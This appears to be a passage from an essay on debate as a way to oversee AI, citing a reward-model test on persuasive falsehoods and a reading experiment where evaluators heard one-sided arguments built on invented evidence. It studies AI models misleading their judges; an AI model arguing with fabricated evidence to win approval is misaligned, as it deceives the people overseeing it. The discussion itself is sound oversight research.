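Sharma and colleagues' test of common misconceptions gives this idea some indirect support, because the reward model was much less likely to prefer a persuasive falsehood when the correction explained the mistake. The test used a reward model to judge single replies, so it doesn't show how well people would judge a full debate.

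The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment heard an argument for only one answer. An opponent could have pointed them to passages that contradicted the argument's invented evidence. Debate works only if contradicting evidence exists and the judge can check it. Both sides of a debate about the burned letter could make the same arguments whether or not the letter mentioned a debt.
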